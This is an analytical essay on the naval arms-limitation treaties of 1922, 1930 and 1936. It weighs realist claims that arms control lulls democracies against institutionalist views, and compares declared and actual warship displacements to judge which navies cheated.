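# Realist and institutionalist explanations of interwar naval arms control

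## What did the interwar naval treaties limit, and what is the dispute about them?

The interwar naval treaties were three agreements, of 1922, 1930 and 1936, that limited the warships of the leading sea powers. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the first two. Only Britain, the United States and France signed the third, as Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaties dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the largest gun-armed warships of the day. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), Michael Krepon, a veteran of American arms control, calls battleships the strategic forces of the 1920s and 1930s. He adds that critics of nuclear arms control later took much of their case from the record of these treaties, which is one reason people still argue about them.

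The 1922 treaty stopped a building race between three of its five signatories, the United States, Britain and Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how each country saw the race. President Woodrow Wilson had called for a navy greater than any other, and American yards were building a new generation of capital ships. The Japanese navy responded by demanding eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its budget grew more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921, when it took almost a third of national spending. British leaders hated the thought of falling behind but doubted that they could outspend the United States. By 1921 all three economies were in a slump. That November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted the three navies to scrap or stop building.

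The main dates are these:

- 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922: nine governments met at the Washington Conference, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), and five of them signed the naval treaty on the last day.
- 1927: a conference at Geneva failed. France and Italy refused to take part, and the governments that came could not agree on how to divide the lighter warships, as the US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, recount.
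- 22 April 1930: the five powers signed a further treaty in London, though only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted its caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
- 29 December 1934: Japan gave notice that it would end the 1922 treaty.
- 15 January 1936: Japan withdrew from a second London conference, which had opened on 9 December 1935. Its delegate had again proposed a "common upper limit", one ceiling for all the navies, and the other delegations had objected, according to a press report of that day, Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*.
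- 25 March 1936: the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan.

### What the treaties capped

Naval limits can be quantitative, capping how many ships or tons a navy may have, or qualitative, capping the size and guns of each ship. The 1922 treaty applied both kinds to capital ships and aircraft carriers. It measured ships by standard displacement, the weight in tons of a ship crewed, armed and supplied for war but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for the boilers). The oil a ship needed to cross an ocean therefore did not count toward its treaty tonnage.

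The 1922 figures in the table come from the official British print, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). The 1930 figures come from NavWeaps' transcription of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, whose cruiser figures match a parliamentary print at the National Library of New Zealand.

| Term | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
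|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total replacement tons (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Largest capital ship (1922) | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| Largest cruiser (1922) | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns |
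| Total cruiser tons (1922) | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap | no cap |
| Heavy cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships | no cap | no cap |
| Light cruisers, guns of 6.1 inches or less (1930) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | no cap | no cap |
| Notice to end the 1922 treaty | two years | two years | two years | two years | two years |

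The tonnage ratio, the agreed relative size of the fleets, comes from the capital-ship row. It works out at 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 on the same scale. If one divides the totals by the 35,000 tons allowed for a single ship, they come to 15, 15, 9, 5 and 5 ships of the largest size. (Some histories, including the one by Somogyi and Blanton, give 500,000 and 300,000 tons for the three big navies. Those numbers have the right ratio, but they aren't the ones in the treaty.)

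The totals in Article IV capped "replacement tonnage", the new ships that each navy could build as its old ones wore out, rather than the fleets of 1922. Separate lists named the ships that each navy could keep in the meantime. Once the United States and Britain had finished a few ships that the treaty allowed them, the listed ships came to 525,850 tons for the United States, 558,950 for Britain and 301,320 for Japan. Japan began at about 57 percent of the American figure and 54 percent of the British one, somewhat below the formula's 60 percent. These comparisons are rough because each navy still rated its existing ships by its own method.

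Every other capital ship had to be made unfit for war within six months of the treaty's coming into force, and sunk, broken up or converted into a target within eighteen. Krepon, counting ships under construction as well as old ones, puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. No one could start a new capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, with exceptions for two British ships and some French and Italian building. The replacement tables ran to 1942, when the three largest fleets would have consisted entirely of new ships, 15 American, 15 British and nine Japanese. The London treaty of 1930 reached the same numbers without new building, by having the United States give up three old capital ships, Britain five and Japan one. It also extended the pause to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy.

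The 5:5:3 ratio also applied to carriers, though France and Italy received a slightly larger share than they did in battleships. Carriers were limited to 27,000 tons each, but each power could have two of up to 33,000 tons and could convert them from hulls it would otherwise have to scrap. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as capital ships on the scrapping list.

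Under the 1922 treaty, a navy could build as many cruisers and other lighter warships as it could pay for, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. Any new warship over either limit counted as a capital ship, unless it was a carrier. Krepon argues that the treaty therefore only diverted the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he calls the ten-year battleship holiday a fiction. That seems too strong, because battleship building did pause. But he is right that the number of lighter ships remained unrestricted, and the Geneva conference of 1927 was an attempt to limit them.

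The 1930 London treaty extended tonnage limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan got better terms than it had in battleships: about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and in destroyers, and equality in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. Its total across these classes was just under 70 percent of the American total. The United States also agreed to spread out construction of its last three heavy cruisers, so that two of its eighteen could not be complete until after the treaty had expired. France and Italy stayed outside this part of the treaty. In case they or another outside power built too much, an "escalator" clause allowed any of the three navies that thought itself endangered to raise its own tonnage after telling the other two, which could then raise theirs in proportion.

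### Bases, companion treaties and the way out

The bargain of 1922 also covered naval bases. According to The National Interest, Japanese planners wanted at least 70 percent of American strength and American planners insisted on 60. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60 and asked in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. Article XIX therefore froze fortifications and naval bases in most of the American, British and Japanese island possessions there, including Guam and the Philippines. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, nor did it cover Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's line for British possessions. Krepon quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's judgment that the treaty secured the home territories of Japan and the United States and also gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

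The same conference produced two political agreements. In the Four-Power Treaty, Britain, France, Japan and the United States promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to confer over disputes about them. The alliance between Britain and Japan ended when the treaty took effect. The Nine-Power Treaty, published in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Principles and Policies to be followed in Matters concerning China* (1925), committed the conference powers to respect China's independence and territory and to uphold equal commercial opportunity there.

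The rules for leaving explain the timing of Japan's exit. The 1922 treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and then on until two years after any signatory gave notice. One notice ended it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. The text of the notice, in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gives 31 December 1936 as the treaty's last day. The Japanese ambassador in Washington, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to be rid of the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, regretted the step but acknowledged that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. The 1930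 treaty needed no notice because it expired on the same day. Japan's abrogation, or ending of its treaty obligations, was lawful, which is a separate matter from whether any navy cheated while the limits were still in force.

At the second London conference, the American delegate, Davis (1936), told the Japanese that the United States could not accept a common upper limit as the basis for an agreement. The treaty that the remaining powers signed in March 1936 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) has no fleet totals or ratios because, according to a statement in the US Senate's hearings on it (ibiblio), every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them. The remaining limits were mostly qualitative. Capital ships stayed at 35,000 tons. Their guns were limited to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 unless all the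 signatories of the 1922 treaty agreed to the change by April 1937. Each party also had to send the others the details of a new ship four months before laying its keel. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942, but a party could depart from the size limits sooner, after three months of consultation, if a country outside the treaty built ships that exceeded them.

### The two schools and their claims

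Realist theories explain what states do by power and insecurity. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must rely on its own strength. Realists therefore expect an arms agreement to reflect the balance of power among its signatories rather than change it. Institutionalist theories hold that rules, information and repeated dealings can make cooperation last among self-interested states. Institutionalists think a government may keep an agreement it is tempted to break if it can see what the others are doing and expects to need them again.

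Both schools use the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive arms make another state less secure and lead it to arm in turn. The race before 1922 fits this pattern fairly well. Warren Harding, Wilson's successor, called the U.S. navy America's first line of defense. Japanese planners thought the same fleet might cross the Pacific, and they wanted sixteen capital ships of their own to deter it. Such a race can leave both sides poorer and more frightened even if neither plans to attack, so a treaty can make everyone safer.

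A revisionist power, whose leaders want to overturn the existing distribution of territory, influence or rank, is a harder case. Reassurance has little effect on such leaders because fear is not their main reason for arming. Other states can find it difficult to tell a frightened government from an ambitious one, since both may order the same ships. A state can also change from one sort to the other when new leaders take over.

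Realists claim that the naval treaties restrained the democracies but not their future enemies. On this account, elected governments comply with an agreement and then let their fleets fall below even the permitted level, because voters welcome the savings. Authoritarian governments cheat or use the years of peace to prepare for war. Krepon reports the plainest version of this charge, that the treaties were to blame for American unpreparedness before the Second World War.

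Institutionalists claim that the treaties produced real cooperation by halting a ruinous naval race and giving governments that distrusted one another a reason to keep dealing with each other. On this account, cooperation ended because leaders determined to overturn the regional order took control in Japan from the men who had signed the treaties. The National Interest comes close to this view. It quotes Katō, who held that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defense, and suggests that war could have been avoided if later Japanese leaders had agreed with him.

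### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about these treaties tend to mix up three questions: why the states agreed, what the agreements did, and why they ended. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

If Britain and Japan signed in 1922 only because they could not afford a naval race with the United States, that would support the realist explanation of why they agreed. It would still leave open whether the treaty made any difference later, when budgets had recovered and the ratio was still in force.

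The treaties' effect is harder to establish, because it depends on what the navies would have built without them. Hughes accepted the freeze on Pacific bases because he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. If he was right, the clause prevented no major bases there that the United States would otherwise have built. Similarly, Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, rather than the treaty, had prevented new warship construction. Krepon adds that American building plans in 1936 did not aim to reach even the permitted strength until 1942. A cap doesn't restrain a navy that is below it unless the treaty itself persuaded politicians that they need not build, which is what the treaty's critics say happened.

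Japan's withdrawal in 1936 is consistent with two explanations of why the treaties ended. They may have worked for a decade and then collapsed because one signatory had a new government with other aims. Or they may have held only while they suited everyone, in which case they never bound the signatories much. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether Japanese leaders accepted the ratio in the 1920s for reasons that might have lasted, or merely tolerated it until they were in a position to refuse.

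## Why do realists say arms control weakens democracies?

Realists criticize the naval treaties for what happened inside Britain and the United States after they signed. During the Second World War, the American columnist Walter Lippmann concluded that the disarmament movement had been "tragically successful" in disarming those who believed in it. Codevilla, Mead and colleagues (2015) recall his verdict in a collection of essays on the Iran nuclear agreement. Dodge (2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. She builds on the work of the strategist Colin Gray and on *The Arms Control Delusion* (1987), by Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, and Angelo Codevilla, a scholar of international relations. Charles Fairbanks and Abram Shulsky made a similar historical argument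 in a 1987 article, and Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is a book-length study of American naval limitation between the wars.

In the realist argument, a hostile government signs only those limits that leave its plans intact. Voters and parliaments in the democracies then treat the treaty as a substitute for defense, which is the lulling effect. The democracies keep the agreement, and even give up weapons it allows but that seem contrary to its "spirit", while the rival uses the loopholes or cheats. The governments that signed are slow to admit that anything is wrong. When they finally discuss the problem, they focus on tonnages and clauses and lose sight of what the rival means to do with its ships.

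These steps don't all depend on one another. A democracy that neglects its fleet is weaker even if its rival keeps every limit. Dodge accepts this and warns that a hostile state's buildup is dangerous even when that state complies perfectly. Proof that Japan kept the treaties would therefore not refute the argument. Nor would Japanese cheating show that anyone in Washington or London had been complacent.

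### Would a hostile state accept a limit that hurts it?

Gray held that arms control capable of solving a state's security problems is "either impossible or unimportant". Enemies need such an agreement but are too hostile to reach one, while states on good terms hardly need one. Codevilla argued that such treaties are either superfluous or futile, because weapons serve a government's objectives and a treaty doesn't change those objectives. The diplomat George Kennan, whom Dodge also quotes, more cautiously called armaments primarily a reflection of international relations "and only secondarily the source of them", which allows that limits on arms could do some good.

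Dodge's best historical case is Britain's attempt to reach a naval understanding with Germany before the First World War. Admiral Tirpitz had argued in 1900 for a fleet so strong that Britain, even if it won a war, would be left too weak at sea to be secure. German officials kept the talks going partly to get through the years in which Britain might strike first, and they demanded political concessions in return for any limit. No agreement followed, which fits Gray's claim that arms control is "impossible". But Britain also turned down reductions that would have left it with 21 dreadnoughts (the new all-big-gun battleships) against Germany's 20, and it went on building. An elected government negotiated with a hostile power for years and kept its naval superiority, so negotiation alone can't be what weakens democracies.

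Gray also overlooks how governments choose. They compare a treaty with what they expect to happen without one, and may accept a painful limit because the alternative is worse. In 1922 Japan could accept 60 percent of a fixed American battleship total or compete with an American fleet that had no limit. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists several reasons a state might sign a deal that disadvantages it, none of which requires the signatories to be on good terms. Each side may gain a different advantage, as in the 1922 trade of battleship ratio against Pacific bases. The two sides may also expect different long-run results. A leader in political trouble at home may want a treaty badly enough to make concessions for it, and a government may be fooled.

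Gray's either-or leaves out pairs of states that are hostile enough to arm but both afraid of war or bankruptcy. The economist Thomas Schelling based his case for nuclear arms control on the shared interest in avoiding such outcomes. Codevilla dismisses this as an ideology that the Soviet Union never held. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks that looks beyond American-Russian experience finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as in better ones. That counts against the claim that arms control is "impossible" in tense periods, although a treaty signed in one might still be unimportant.

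### Do treaties make voters neglect defense?

Realists argue that the lulling effect works through domestic politics. Once a government has presented a treaty as a triumph, asking for more warships looks like admitting that the treaty achieved less than claimed. Legislators who would rather save the money or spend it elsewhere then have a respectable reason to refuse. Walter Russell Mead, in the collection by Codevilla and colleagues, calls the 1922 treaty an American success because it brought parity with Britain, a lead over every other navy, and lower naval spending. But he also thinks it created an illusion of safety and may thereby have made the Second World War more likely.

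Democracies may have been reluctant to spend on their navies before they signed any treaty. Dodge herself writes that interwar agreements made it easier for democracies to justify disarmament they already wanted because they were exhausted by war and then impoverished by the Depression. She also quotes William Van Cleave, who took part in the American-Soviet missile talks of the 1970s, as saying that Western democracies always have arms control, with or without a treaty, because budgets, the press and public opinion restrain them. If that is right, the treaty gave politicians an excuse for a decision they had mostly made already, which could tip a close vote but can't explain a decade of small naval budgets.

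The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles, is a good test because historians have documented the American side in detail. Dodge counts it among the agreements that cost the United States its lead in missile defense. Maurer traces how the American position developed. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted a dozen defensive sites. The Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, which covered two of them, and the money survived only because the vice president broke the tie. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed in missile defense but concluded that Congress would not pay for more any time soon, so they began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would fund. In this case reluctance to spend led to the treaty, whereas the lulling argument holds that treaties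 cause the reluctance.

The rest of Maurer's account gives the critics more support. By the summer of 1970, senators seemed more willing to pay for additional sites to protect missile fields, and Laird and Packard wanted to reopen the matter. But the United States had by then proposed low limits, and the Soviet Union had accepted them in principle. The final treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. So even if a treaty doesn't make voters complacent, it may fix in law a level of spending that they would have raised a year or two later. This effect is smaller than the one realists allege but more believable, and it could apply to navies too.

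Michael Krepon thinks that warnings about arms control lulling democracies have a poor record. His *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) collects examples from the Senate's debate on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of pacts that turn out to be a first step toward disaster. The strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé feared the psychological atmosphere the treaty had created, and later predicted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would destroy NATO, which still exists. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Maxwell Taylor, worried about "euphoria" in the West, so the Senate demanded safeguards as a condition of its consent, and the United States later carried out more than 700 underground tests.

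Krepon calls these warnings false alarms, but the last one seems to have worked. The generals said they feared complacency, and they got a testing program that might otherwise have been smaller. The episode shows that arms control doesn't automatically lull a democracy, since a legislature that expects complacency can guard against it. Henry Kissinger took both sides. When urging Congress to approve the 1972 agreements, he said that the country could not be asked to keep up tension merely to carry out programs its survival required. Later, in a passage that Dodge quotes, he conceded that the talks might have had "a perverse effect" on the willingness of some in Congress and the administration to face the Soviet buildup.

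Systematic studies offer little support for the lulling effect. In a 1987 study of Cold War agreements, Sean Lynn-Jones considered both this effect and the opposite possibility, that arms control stimulates military programs, and found no general lulling effect. Knopf (1998), in *How Rational Is "The Rational Public"?*, tested classical realists' low opinion of the public against American attitudes to military spending from 1965 to 1991. On balance, the results favored the view that the public is rational, though he added caveats and called for more research. His finding is evidence against the claim that the public loses interest in defense out of wishful thinking. It is less of a problem for a realist who argues that voters respond sensibly to what they hear, and that their leaders tell them the treaty has made them safe.

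### Do democracies comply while dictatorships cheat?

Compliance asymmetry is the claim that democracies keep arms agreements more faithfully than authoritarian states do. Dodge sensibly argues that divided powers, checks and balances, and relative openness make it nearly impossible for an American government to subvert an agreement on purpose. A dictator has no such obstacles, and his public may know nothing of a violation, approve of it, or be unable to do anything about it.

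That explains why a democracy would have trouble hiding a violation, but not why an authoritarian government would want to commit one. Dodge supplies the motive by treating authoritarian and revisionist states as roughly the same group, which they need not be. An authoritarian government content with its position has little to gain by cheating, while an elected government with a grievance may have much to gain. If the motive for cheating comes from revisionist aims, regime type matters only because it affects how well a government can keep secrets.

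Secrecy also makes violations hard to count. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* says that the Reagan administration alleged seven Soviet violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. A 1988 report directed by Gloria Duffy called all but one of the allegations "inaccurate, ambiguous, or no longer relevant". The Soviet Union did cheat, and admitted in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But counting democracies' accusations can't establish that dictatorships cheat.

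Dodge adds that democracies obey the spirit of agreements as well as the letter. Her main example is that the United States has refrained from nuclear testing even though the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. She dates the halt to the period after President Clinton signed the treaty, but the last American test was in September 1992, four years before he signed, so here too the restraint came first. Similarly, if an interwar navy built fewer ships than its treaty allowed, one can't tell from the number of ships whether its government was honoring the spirit of the treaty or saving money.

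For the interwar period Dodge relies mostly on Germany. She writes that both Germany and Japan exceeded the tonnage that the Washington agreements permitted, but Germany never signed the Washington treaty. Its naval limits came from the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, imposed by the victors, and from a bilateral agreement with Britain in 1935. A defeated country's evasion of terms it hated is weak evidence about how states treat limits they have bargained for. Japan is the better test because it did bargain for its limits, and its exit fits the theory poorly. It gave two years' formal notice, which a government that ignores inconvenient treaties would have no need to do. Realists can answer that lawful notice was easy to give and alarmed people less than open defiance would have. They can add that the notice does not show what Japanese yards had done in the meantime, which only a ship-by-ship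 comparison can settle.

### Why would a government keep quiet about a violation?

Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, asked in a 1961 article what a democracy would do after it had detected a violation. According to Codevilla and colleagues, he answered that Western governments turn to arms control to get past their troubles, so they have little wish to take on new ones. The officials who promoted a treaty would also indict themselves by admitting that it had failed, so their personal interest coincides with the violator's.

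Dodge gives the example of the German battleship *Bismarck*. When people questioned whether it was within its announced 35,000 tons, the Admiralty's director of plans, who had helped negotiate the agreement with Germany, replied that the main safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. Dodge also describes how the United States responded to a Russian missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. American officials raised the matter with Russia for at least a year before the State Department announced the violation in 2014. The United States took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission and withdrew only in 2019. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Dodge quotes on Germany's evasions of Versailles, thought that such hesitation encouraged bolder violations.

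But the incentive to keep quiet about cheating applies to the leaders who made the treaty, and in a democracy they lose elections. Their successors may have the opposite incentive. The Reagan administration, which distrusted the agreements of the 1970s, issued three lists of alleged violations in three years and, according to Duffy, exaggerated. Opposition politicians, newspapers and admirals who want bigger budgets also have reasons to publicize cheating. So silence is likely only while the leaders who made the treaty hold office and few of their rivals have access to the intelligence. That may still give the other side several years to build battleships.

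Finally, realists argue that arms control changes what people debate once they suspect a problem. Wallop and Codevilla wrote that the interwar agreements led democracies to discuss the military problems posed by Germany and Japan in terms of the agreements and of international law. Gray made a similar complaint about the Cold War, arguing that negotiators concentrated on whether the two forces were roughly equal when they should have asked what each side would be free to do with its forces in a conflict. Codevilla gives the example of the first American-Soviet missile agreement, which limited launchers because they were easy to verify, although the missiles inside them mattered more. The Soviet Union then put far more capable missiles into the launchers it was allowed.

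Any agreement has to define what it limits, so some of this is unavoidable. The harm arises only if officials stop asking the larger question, and counting a rival's ships can prompt that question as easily as replace it. Winston Churchill complained in 1932 that disarmament talks had drawn leaders' attention to technical comparisons they would otherwise never have heard of, and had "intensified the suspicions and the anxieties of the nations". Dodge quotes him in support of her case, but suspicion and anxiety are nearly the opposite of being lulled, so the quotation supports the lulling effect only with some further explanation. Perhaps ministers grew more anxious while voters grew complacent, or perhaps the talks set Britain against its friends and distracted it from its enemies.

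### The realism that ignores regime type

All of this depends on what goes on inside states. Structural realism, the version of the theory associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, leaves that out. In "The False Promise of International Institutions", published in the mid-1990s, he argued that institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. He named two obstacles to cooperation. A state may fear that its partner will cheat. It also cares about relative gains, meaning that it may refuse a bargain from which both sides profit if the other side would profit more. (Institutionalists reply that monitoring can ease the fear of cheating, and that relative gains do not always matter so much.)

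The events of 1922 fit his second point well. The United States and Japan quarreled over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of American naval strength, even though either figure would have ended the arms race and saved both treasuries a great deal of money.

Mearsheimer's theory gives no reason to expect democracies to be more trusting or honest than other states. A British cabinet has as much reason as a Japanese one to watch its rival, guard against cheating and perhaps cheat first. He would expect both to stay wary under a treaty and to drop it once it no longer suited them. Evidence that democracies let down their guard while dictatorships cheated would support Dodge over Mearsheimer, while evidence that every navy exploited the rules about equally would support Mearsheimer. Critics of the treaties sometimes borrow from both theories, but the same record can't confirm both.

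### Can arms control be both irrelevant and harmful?

The case against the treaties appears contradictory. Gray and Codevilla suggest that arms control makes no important difference. Dodge agrees that treaties do not fundamentally alter the dangers posed by revisionist powers, but also says they leave democracies worse armed. If a treaty merely reflects political relations, it is unclear how it can do so much damage.

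The best reply is that the two statements are about different countries. A treaty may have no effect on a hostile government's aims but a large effect on a democracy's budget debate. Signing it changes what the democracy's ministers can ask for and what its voters think they need, while the rival's admirals carry on as before. This reply is consistent, but it requires realists to grant that rules and promises can change what at least some powerful states do. That is close to what institutionalists say and hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's view.

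It also raises the question of why the hostile power bothers to negotiate. Dodge answers that rivals use treaties to restrain the American programs that trouble them most. But if a treaty can restrain an important program, a democracy could try to use one in the same way. Maurer calls this arms control for advantage and cites the 10-to-6 ratio that Britain and the United States obtained over Japan as an example. Mead praises the 1922 treaty on similar grounds. The dispute is then about which side gained more from a particular treaty, and Gray's general rule no longer helps settle it.

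Dodge also makes two claims about rivals that seem to conflict. She argues that they build weapons for their own purposes, with little regard for what the United States does, so American restraint earns nothing in return. Elsewhere she holds that weak enforcement and visible weakness encourage them. These claims can both be true if an aggressive government does not return favors but does take advantage of weakness. In that case, a democracy's strength can influence its rival, and a treaty that preserved a favorable balance would have some value.

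### What would refute the argument?

The realist account is worth testing only if some possible record would count against it. These findings would:

- The American army shrank or stagnated along with the navy. No treaty limited the army, so equal neglect of both would point to thrift and isolationism as the cause. For the lulling effect to hold, the navy should have suffered more than other spending did.
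- Legislators who voted against new ships in the 1920s seldom mentioned the treaties. If lulling was at work, they should have cited the treaties as a reason that the ships were unnecessary.
- Japan gave up warships that it wanted and could have paid for. A hostile or ambitious state would then have accepted a limit that hurt.
- Democratic navies broke or stretched the limits about as much as the others, or Japan kept them in years when cheating would have paid.
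- Ministers who had negotiated a treaty exposed violations promptly and asked for money to respond.
- Democracies stayed slow to build after the treaties had lost their power to reassure. Japan's notice of December 1934 should have woken anyone whom the 1922 treaty had lulled. The modest American building plans of 1936 suggest that something besides the treaty was holding the navy back, unless one thinks that complacency takes years to wear off.

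## Who broke the naval limits, and who kept them?

The central limit of 1922 held for as long as the treaty was in force. From 1922 to the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan began no new capital ships apart from the two that the treaty allowed Britain. Jon Hoffman, a US Marine officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, points out that Japan completed no new battleships in fifteen years. Its navy had asked for sixteen capital ships, so Japan gave up ships that it wanted, though it is doubtful that it could have paid for them. According to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022), Admiral Katō, who devised the sixteen-ship plan, said after hearing of the American invitation that there was no chance of building such a fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan.

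Most of the cheating concerned the size of individual ships. A navy could exceed a size limit by building a ship heavier than it declared to the other powers, or by openly reading a clause in its own favor. Only the false declaration is clearly a breach of good faith, and the distinction matters because compliance asymmetry is a claim about good faith.

The table compares declared and actual standard displacement, in tons. Dodge takes the German figures from Barton Whaley, and the figures for the Japanese and American excesses come from Hoffman.

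| Ship or class | Declared | Actual | Limits in force during construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck*, German battleship, begun 1936 | 35,000 | 41,700 | Anglo-German agreement of 1935; size limits from 1937 |
| *Admiral Hipper*, German heavy cruiser, begun 1935 | 10,000 | 14,475 | Anglo-German agreement of 1935; size limits from 1937 |
| Japanese heavy cruisers of the 1920s | 10,000 or less | up to 3,000 more | Washington treaty; London treaty from 1930 |
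| *Mogami* class, Japanese light cruisers, begun from 1931 | 8,500 | within the same range of excess | Washington and London treaties |
| *Gorizia*, Italian heavy cruiser of the *Zara* class | 10,000 | more than declared | Washington treaty |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, American carriers | 33,000 | 36,000 | Washington treaty |

*Bismarck* exceeded its declared size by 19 percent and *Admiral Hipper* by 45 percent. The worst Japanese cruisers were about 30 percent over, and the American carriers were 9 percent over.

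The evidence for *Gorizia* is thin because it comes from an unsourced post in *WWII*, a message board thread. According to the post, the ship went into dock at Gibraltar in 1936 for repairs after an internal explosion, and the British naval constructors who saw her hull realized that Italy had understated her displacement. The story is plausible, because a constructor can estimate a ship's weight from the shape of its hull below the waterline, but the post gives no figure.

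### Germany's two sets of limits

Germany was bound by the Treaty of Versailles rather than the Washington treaty. Versailles limited each new German battleship to 10,000 tons and each new cruiser to 6,000, and it banned submarines. Dodge, following Whaley, dates the first breaches of the tonnage limits to the early 1920s. She adds that every large warship Germany built in the 1920s and 1930s violated at least one agreement.

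The governments of the Weimar Republic, which had elections, a free press and a parliament, were the first to break the naval clauses, before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. *Long Term Deception*, an article published by the CIA, describes how Whaley divided Germany's deceptions between the wars into three phases, and says that a British analyst in 1938 would have been unwise to look back only as far as Hitler's arrival. The Nuremberg prosecutors' file on Admiral Raeder, the navy's commander, includes the *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy*, listed under the name Scherff. This outline for a history of the years 1919 to 1939 covers evasion of Versailles and secret rearmament as well as Hitler's own naval program.

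The Weimar case fits poorly with Dodge's argument that open government makes cheating hard. She also reports that almost all German politicians, industrialists and military leaders supported the violations and helped to cover them up, and a parliament can expose a violation only if some of its members want to.

Germany's neighbors could not claim ignorance either, since Britain and France had almost unlimited access to sites in Germany for the first several years. Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who campaigned for disarmament, later wrote that the inspection system had not failed but that no one had enforced it after 1925. He blamed the lack of any general will to do so.

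In June 1935 (1936 according to Dodge), Britain replaced the naval clauses of Versailles with the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany to build a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage. The British government preferred a limit that Hitler said he accepted to one he was ignoring. But Britain was not entitled to amend Versailles alone, and France, which had also signed it, had no part in the new agreement. The agreement therefore counts to some extent against Britain's record of keeping its treaties.

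Germany began *Admiral Hipper* within weeks of the agreement and *Bismarck* a year later. The agreement set a ratio between the two fleets, which doesn't by itself limit the size of a ship. Germany accepted the size limits of the 1936 London treaty, including 35,000 tons for a battleship, in a second agreement with Britain in July 1937, when both ships were already under construction. One could argue that Germany had designed them before the size limits applied to it, but that doesn't excuse the false figures, which Germany maintained after accepting the limits. Understating a ship's size also made it count for less of the 35 percent than it should have. Hitler renounced the agreements in April 1939, before *Bismarck* was finished.

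### Why Britain discounted the evidence

The British had several chances to learn *Bismarck*'s true size. Germany had told them her beam and draught (the depth of hull below the waterline), and these figures described an unusually broad and shallow battleship. The director of naval construction and some senior officers concluded that Germany meant to use her against Russia in the shallow Baltic. By early 1937, others in the Naval Intelligence Division thought that the Germans were probably lying and that the real ship was larger and deeper. This account comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, and should be treated with some caution, though it fits what Whaley found.

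In Whaley's version, as Dodge reports it, the director of naval construction explained away discrepancies on the grounds that German designers "are not pressed to be meticulously accurate". After the British sank *Bismarck* in May 1941, they questioned the survivors and began to see how wrong they had been. Even then, the Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates. It accepted the truth only when the Soviet navy handed over its own estimate, seventeen months after the sinking.

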